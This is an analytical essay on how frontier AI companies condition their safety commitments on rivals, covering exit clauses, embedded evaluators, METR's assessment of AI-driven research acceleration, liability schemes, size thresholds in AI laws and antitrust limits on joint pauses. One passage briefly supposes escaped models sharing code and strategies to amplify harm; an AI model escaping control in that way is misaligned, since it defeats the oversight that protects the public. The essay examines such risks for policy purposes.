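Anthropic's promise to pause if it could not protect a dangerous model always had an exception. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that Anthropic made the exception much broader in October 2024. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

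The exit clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the pause was binding. The research centre GovAI thinks Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company gave three reasons for dropping the promise in February:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
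- Governments had acted slowly and were now more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. GovAI points out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any if-then commitment has this weakness if the company that would bear the consequences also runs the test.

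Since February, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a risk report every three to six months, and publicly grade itself on a list of safety goals. It will go further only under certain conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that can replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

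| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
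| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better, and that Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under the first promise, Anthropic must do more when it has a long lead, much as a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model uses its lead to take precautions. But Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may never have such a lead. The second promise is also fragile, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it.

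The third promise is based on comparing the effort or money each firm spends on a safeguard, without considering what each can afford. Suppose that two invented firms, L and F, with revenues of $60 billion and $2 billion, both made this promise. It could become a serious burden only for F. If F developed a better safeguard for $20 million, L could copy it for 0.03% of its revenue. If L developed one for $600 million, F would have to make a significant effort to match it, even though the cost would be 30% of its revenue.

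Anthropic itself decides whether any of these conditions holds, and admits that it will often lack information and have to use its best judgement. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve each risk report. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company, must approve it too. This extra approval makes the excuse harder to use, but it still comes from within the company.

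### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exit clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which had none when it was first published in 2023. If a rival developed or released a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it required of itself. It would first have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, share information to support it, and remain more protective than the rival.

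The last condition sets a floor, which Anthropic's old clause lacked, but the floor depends on the rival's safeguards. If a careless firm gave up nearly all of its safeguards, OpenAI could give up most of its own and still be more protective.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors either. In February 2025 the company wrote that following its own framework might depend on whether other developers would "adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025, but still argued that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". It also kept the option of adjusting security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

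This option could limit how long the leader carries its burden. If the lag that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models in cybersecurity applied more widely, a leader with Google's clause could relax the protection of each model after about half a year, when a follower released a similar open-weight model. The follower could not undo this by becoming more careful later, because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

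When Williams and colleagues reviewed thirteen organisations' frameworks in October 2025, at least six compared their risks with those of competitors' models in some way. These included Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose wording was vaguer than the others'.

### When a rival's weak safeguards are a good excuse

The argument for an exit clause is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model, Anthropic's filters may not prevent much. Williams and colleagues accept this logic but point out that it holds only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since a terrorist can do more harm by combining models with different strengths.

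The excuse that a firm's own safeguards hardly matter is weaker for accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people if it has more users. If a leader with thirty times as many users as a follower copied the follower's lower standard, it would expose thirty times as many people as the follower does. The largest firms therefore have the least reason to use this excuse.

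Loss of control is similar, because the danger adds up across firms. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one of two independent models does so is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that models that escaped might share code and strategies, or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

A company would also have to establish that its rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, which is difficult from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not say for certain whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and it knew far more about Opus 4 than about any rival's model. Competitive pressure would probably lead a company to overestimate how capable its rival's model is and underestimate how careful the rival is. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting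 an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Even perfect judgement would not prevent standards from eroding. They could drop suddenly if one company defected and others lowered their safeguards to stay competitive. They could also erode through many small steps that each looked harmless. If ten decisions each raised the total risk by 5%, the risk would end up 63% higher.

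### Promises that no firm can afford

Anthropic's best defence is that its unconditional promise was not credible either. GovAI describes three options the company had. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exit clause, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its share of the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the last option, partly because it had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

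This is mostly convincing, since an observer who never expected Anthropic to pause learned little about its future behaviour when it withdrew the promise. But the withdrawal also removed a possible way of warning the public. GovAI expects that a developer that stopped work would get far more attention than one that published a report calling the risk unacceptable and carried on. It also worries that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

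The defence only covers promises that are too burdensome for a firm to keep alone, though. GovAI suggests several that Anthropic could easily have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain level of capability.

A firm can afford to make a promise without conditions if the promise is scaled to its resources. If L and F each promised 1% of revenue for safety, L would pay $600 million a year and F $20 million, and neither would fall far behind if the other broke its word. They would need to attach conditions only to promises of larger sacrifices, such as a long pause. If each instead had to promise a flat $600 million, F could do so only on the condition that somebody else paid.

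### What companies did about their 2023 promises

Anthropic's reports on itself suggest that companies take their own rules fairly seriously but depart from them in small ways. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had omitted some basic techniques from other rounds. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed work.

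Broader evidence comes from the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House, most of them in 2023. The companies all signed the same eight promises, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

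| Signed | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Adobe 50.0%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Cohere 43.3%, Palantir 36.7%, Scale AI 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

(The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

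Early signatories scored higher on average, but not because they signed early. Six of the seven also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body for leading developers, and these six had the highest scores. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored no better than the weakest of the September group.

Company size explains less of the difference in scores. Apple, one of the most valuable companies in the world, came last by a wide margin, while Anthropic, a much smaller company, came second. The high scorers were mostly companies whose main AI business was building frontier models, so the promises fitted their work and they probably already had staff working on these subjects.

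The identical wording also produced some odd results. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. On protecting model weights, the average score was only 17% and eleven companies scored zero, including some that largely do not develop models. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or to their place in the supply chain. They base this on differences in the companies' work, not their wealth, but it still counts against giving every company the same list.

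The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company might guard its weights well and have good reason not to say how. The researchers also did not compare the companies' conduct before and after signing, so the scores cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The White House had set up no way to check compliance, and reading hundreds of company documents, however carefully, could not make up for that.

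### What an outsider would have to see

An equal ban seems much easier to check than a proportional rule. If every developer promises not to start a large training run before January, an inspector only has to check whether each one has started. To enforce a proportional rule, the inspector also needs a figure everyone trusts for each developer's revenue, compute or lead.

Firms can shift or dispute all of these figures. A developer that sells its models through a cloud company might count the customer's whole payment as revenue, or only the part the developer receives. One of the two estimates of DeepSeek's revenue is twice the other, so a charge based on revenue could double depending on which estimate the regulator used.

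Research compute is also hard to measure from outside. Suppose L has 200 units of compute, half for research and half for customers, and has to cut its research compute by 30%, to 70 units. It reports 70 but runs another 10 units of research labeled as customer service. L has made only two-thirds of the required cut, and an outsider couldn't detect this by counting its chips, because the total hasn't changed.

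A developer's lead is the hardest figure to establish, since it depends on the unreleased models of at least two firms. If the rule scaled the leader's burden to its lead, the leader would want to understate that lead and its rivals would want to exaggerate it.

But equal rules are not always easy to check either. How easily outsiders can check a rule depends mostly on whether a breach would leave visible evidence. A model release is public, but hardly anyone can see whether a researcher at Anthropic used a new model on day 9 of its 14-day wait. An equal cap of 20 units of research compute is no easier to check than a percentage cut, because both require the same measurement.

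A regulator could also simplify a proportional rule by using a few broad bands. For example, developers with revenue above $10 billion might have to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, and the others 30 days. L would have to hide five-sixths of its revenue to get into the lower band, so an error of 10% or 20% in its revenue figure would not change its waiting period. Only firms near the boundary would have much reason to dispute their figures.

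Another advantage of simple equal rules is that they can serve as focal points, which are choices people expect others to make because they stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon, though neither was better than the alternatives.

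AI developers could use a rule such as "nobody trains a larger model before January" as a focal point. They could agree on it without settling how much each should sacrifice, and all of them would recognise a breach. If a formula instead requires 31% from one firm and 12% from another, any firm can ask why the numbers are not slightly different, and one that falls a little short can say it read the formula differently.

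Still, more than one rule could treat the firms equally. They could accept the same delay, the same cap or the same percentage cut, and L and F would disagree about which to choose because each affects L's lead differently. Focal points probably help most once the firms have decided what kind of restriction they want and need a number that nobody will keep trying to renegotiate.

### Embedded evaluators

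The argument for embedded evaluators is that people inside a company can see most of the figures and actions that outsiders cannot. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does, including commercially sensitive details of its computing and training that it won't publish. Evaluators must be expert enough to recognise a misleading test, and they may not own shares in the company.

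Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing their assessments. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Other evaluators get less access and independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

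On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. This shortfall matters for any rule that compares firms. If inspectors can see Anthropic's research compute but not OpenAI's, they can confirm Anthropic's 30% cut but not whether OpenAI has matched it.

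### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most revealing outside check so far was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the check from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

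METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The figure matters because Anthropic's own policy counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects twice the earlier rate and the cause is plausibly AI automating research. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks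 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. Because some of those models do not exist yet, whether any current model counts as "highly capable" and triggers the promises about competitors can still be disputed. If one does, somebody will have to decide whether Anthropic has a significant lead, and METR could not determine that by inspecting Anthropic alone.

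A threshold of exactly 2 was bound to be hard to apply. METR's estimate from Anthropic's test scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The threshold is an equal-action rule in that every developer could adopt the same number, but checking it takes as much judgement as checking any proportional rule.

The public cannot repeat the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, a much broader right than the one it has agreed with the embedded team. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's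 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

McCandlish's reason is good, since a disclosure that speeds up rivals adds to the danger. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, and METR's own staff disagreed about parts of it, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

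Redaction would matter less for a simple restriction. An evaluator could confirm that Anthropic's research compute had fallen by 30%, or that nobody had used a new model for 14 days, without revealing how much compute Anthropic has or what the model can do. Evaluators could check a proportional rule the same way if they used the same definitions at every firm and published only whether each firm had complied. An equal rule would then lose much of its advantage in being easy to check.

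The checks would have to be continuous. METR's fieldwork took 78 days, longer than the shorter version of Amodei's proposed waiting period, so a firm could break its promise and the waiting period could end before a one-off study reported anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a delay in detecting cheating can be enough to make pacing fail.

The work need not be too much for a follower. The whole assessment took about half a year of one person's time, though Anthropic's staff must have spent time on it too. The supply of trained people may be the tighter limit. Placing six researchers at each of ten developers would take sixty people who understand frontier models but own no shares in the companies that build them.

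### Shared liability

Many of the people who could judge an AI developer's safeguards already work for its rivals. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes giving those rivals a financial reason to make such judgments. Under his scheme, called shared residual liability, if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. American deposit insurance uses a similar kind of formula to set banks' contributions.

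Suppose that F causes $50 billion of damage and can pay only $5 billion. L and a third developer have to pay the other $45 billion, and the formula assigns two-thirds of it, or $30 billion, to L. If an audit of F would lower the annual chance of such an accident by one percentage point, it would be worth $300 million a year to L. L would gladly pay for the whole $50 million audit, and F would no longer have to give up 2.5% of its revenue to be safer.

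Shared liability would also change what a firm does when it discovers that a rival has weak safeguards. A firm with an exit clause can respond by weakening its own safeguards to save money. If it shared liability, it would have a reason to complain, offer help or share its safety tools, because it might have to pay for the rival's accident. Friedman expects developers to form mutual insurance arrangements, as many large American law firms have done despite competing with each other.

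The proposal would work better against careless followers than against a careless leader. F would have to contribute if L caused a catastrophe, but F has few people who could inspect L, and L has little reason to let them in. F might also go bankrupt before paying its share, and then the threat of a larger bill would not make it more watchful. A catastrophe could also be too large for the whole industry to pay for. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than all of these developers could pay together.

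Regulators would also need figures for each firm's revenue and compute, the same figures that make other proportional rules hard to enforce. Each firm would want its own figures to look small, but here its rivals would want to expose any underreporting, because they would have to pay whatever it avoided. They could do this only if they were allowed to see each other's figures, which competition law may restrict.

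## Exemptions for smaller firms and the charge of regulatory capture

Friedman's scheme would keep weaker developers subject to the rules and make stronger ones pay for some of their mistakes. Lawmakers have mostly done something simpler, excusing smaller developers from the most expensive duties. The exemptions also give a leader such as Anthropic an answer to critics who suspect it of wanting rules that only it can afford.

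### How the laws measure size

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) described it as probably the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

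Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on the risks of models they use internally.

The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which might require another law. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year.

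New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An amendment adopted California's thresholds, replacing the test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

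The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers have to report too, but the clause that sets the fines mentions only large ones. Large developers must also pay the regulator's costs in "pro rata shares", but the clause doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the costs came to $10 million and only the invented firms L and F were paying, F would owe $5 million if they split the costs evenly and about $320,000 if they split them in proportion to revenue.

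The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses mainly training compute to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of its developer's revenue. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

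The EU act offers small and medium-sized firms relief such as simpler ways to comply, priority access to supervised test environments and lower ceilings on many fines. But a small firm with a systemic-risk model still has to meet that tier's duties. The EU generally counts a firm as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in annual turnover, so F, with its $2 billion, would be far too big.

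Anthropic's June 2026 proposal combines the two approaches. It would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic shared an early draft of a federal bill with members of Congress in November, and the bill is one of several competing proposals.

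| Law or proposal | Who has the full duties | Smaller developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Lighter duties if over 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Lighter duties if over 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Over 10²⁵ calculations, at any revenue | Some relief, but no exemption from the tier | In force |
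| Anthropic's June proposal | Over 10²⁵ calculations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | No duties | Draft bill |

Another candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original version would have blocked new state duties in several areas, but a revision announced in November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control the new Congress but not the White House, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

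Revenue is an imperfect measure of danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a model as powerful as Anthropic's without being subject to California's full requirements, although it would be covered under Anthropic's spending test.

A $500 million threshold is also too low to help most of the developers now competing with the leaders. F would be covered, as would Z.ai and Moonshot if they kept up their September revenue for a full year. The burden relative to revenue is greatest just above the threshold. If a law required a $50 million audit, a firm with revenue of $501 million would spend about 10% of it on the audit and L would spend 0.08%, while a firm with revenue of $499 million would be exempt.

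New York's maximum fine of $3 million equals about 26 minutes of L's revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so L would risk $1.8 billion and F $60 million. Anthropic also wants fines to rise with global revenue, though its framework gives no percentage. On this point the leader is asking for a burden that would fall mostly on itself and its largest rivals.

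### The charge that leaders want rules their rivals cannot afford

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule adds $1 to L's cost of serving each customer and $4 to F's. If F has to raise its price by $4, L can raise its own by nearly as much and keep almost $3 more per customer. L benefits even if F stays in business, and it doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

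This mechanism works best when the cost grows with sales. An audit costs the same however many customers a firm has, so it gives F little reason to raise its prices. The audit helps L only if it drives rivals out or keeps new ones from entering. F could survive a $50 million audit with the $100 million profit assumed earlier, but a start-up with $100 million in revenue probably couldn't. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore strongest where audits apply to very small firms, which size thresholds exempt.

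David Sacks has made the charge most persistently. According to Kahn, Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. In August he added that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI" (the DMV issues driving licences in America), where models would wait for approval. Vice President Vance's "Trojan horse" remark was vaguer. According to TechRadar, he found it "a little bit weird" for companies to beg for regulation, but he did not specify which rule would harm which firm.

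Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

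The texts of the laws largely support him. Neither state requires a start-up with $100 million in revenue to write a safety framework, and Anthropic's own proposal would exempt it entirely. But "smaller competitors" covers a wide range of firms. The proposal would impose the same evaluations and reports on a developer with $600 million in AI revenue as on Anthropic, which earns about a hundred times as much. Sacks's queue would also be a problem for a firm of that size, because the firm may depend on a single model, while a leader can keep selling several others.

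Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway because of the computing it requires. If he is right, even a fairly small compliance cost could matter to a firm that is already struggling to pay for chips. If the firm failed, it would also be hard to tell whether the rule or the price of chips was the cause.

### The charge that a freeze keeps the leader in front

Exempting small firms from paperwork does not address a different complaint, that a common slowdown would preserve the companies' current ranking. Several people who work for or sympathize with companies trailing the leaders made this case in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR story carried by WKAR.

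David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that an industry-wide freeze would let the owner of today's strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a private, blanket slowdown "is not a neutral safety policy", because it would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most compute, capital and distribution.

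Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, worried that if leaders gain control of a market, smaller firms can no longer compete on quality and must either sell themselves to a leader or close. A freeze can have this effect even without expensive audits, because L can live on its customers' payments in the meantime, while a start-up still has to pay its staff but has no better model to show investors.

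Bellamy and Frosst have an obvious interest in the outcome, but their argument holds for any equal delay. It is weaker as a prediction about sales, because not all customers buy the strongest model. If they did, Z.ai could not earn as much as it does with models that are months behind. During a freeze, followers could still compete on price, service and local languages, but they could not win customers who will pay only for the best model.

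| Rule | Would compliance costs shut out small rivals? | Would it preserve the leader's position? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit for every developer | Yes | Only if the cost slows followers |
| Audit above $500 million in revenue | Mainly a danger for firms just above the threshold | Only if the cost slows covered followers |
| Same pause for every developer | Not directly, but start-ups may run out of money | Yes |
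| Same percentage cut in research compute | Not directly | Yes, as a ratio |
| Same absolute cap on research compute | No | No, it narrows the lead |
| Wait only for models that advance the frontier | No | No, it narrows the lead |

Sacks's capture charge best fits the first row, and Bellamy's best fits the third and fourth. Amodei's reply about exemptions answers Sacks, but it answers Bellamy only if the exemption also covers the slowdown. Amodei's own waiting period would probably let a follower catch up, under the more likely reading of his outline. A leader that proposed an identical pause for everyone would not answer Bellamy by citing its support for exempting small firms from audits.

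### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on whether regulation favours large technology firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. The GDPR is fairly close to an equal-action rule because most of its duties apply to firms of every size, though it gives small firms some relief from record-keeping.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites' use of vendors for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. Both changes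 had faded by the end of 2018, though the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found a larger effect on new products, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and the number of new apps entering fell by half. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), by Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, compared firms with more and less exposure to the EU market. Exposed firms' profits fell by about 8% and sales by about 2%. Small technology firms did worse than average, but the researchers found no significant effect on the largest technology companies.

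These studies support Sacks's general suspicion, but they apply better to a law that would require outside audits of every AI developer than to SB 53, which covers only a handful of companies. The markets also differ, because a website can replace a small analytics vendor within a week, while few firms can enter the market for frontier models with or without regulation. Google and Facebook could gain from the GDPR without having lobbied for it, so a leading company's gain from a rule is poor evidence that it proposed the rule for that reason.

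The vendor study also suggests that exemptions have limits. Websites seem to have chosen large vendors partly because these looked safer to work with under the new law. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer one that an independent evaluator has reviewed. A start-up exempt from the review would save money but could lose the hospital's business, and might end up paying for a review anyway.

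France provides evidence on the effects of size thresholds because many of its labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They found that an unusual number of firms stayed just below 50 employees. The rules cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and small firms benefited most.

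This gives some support to Amodei's claim that exemptions can advantage small competitors. It also suggests that developers may adjust their behaviour to stay exempt. An AI company is unlikely to turn away customers to keep its revenue under $500 million, but it could easily end a training run just short of 10²⁶ calculations. Doing so might slow the company slightly, which would be welcome, or lead it to find methods that get more capability from less compute.

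### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Developers could avoid many of these disputes by negotiating a slowdown among themselves, with whatever allowance for size they could all accept, but this would be risky under American antitrust law. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn some, including simple agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks a lot like one of those.

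Safety may not be an acceptable defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

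Felstead discusses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. The legal risk depends on how the scheme is set up. If each firm decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract between the firms carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each firm and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still limits another firm's output.

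Exact terms, inspections and penalties for cheating make a joint pause more credible to rivals, but they also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement because they are evidence of what the firms agreed to. An identical 30% cut in each firm's research compute might look especially bad, because cartels have often limited output by giving each member a quota based on its existing market share.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent paid subscribers nationwide. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs claim that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and that the other companies joined the deal by endorsing Amodei's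 essay the day he published it. They also cite the July employees' letter as an early sign of coordination.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" as a substitute for each company's own responsibility, but not to a company slowing down on its own. The companies' best defence is presumably that nobody agreed to anything specific, since none of the chief executives had named a model that they would delay. The same lack of specifics made their endorsements weak evidence of sincerity.

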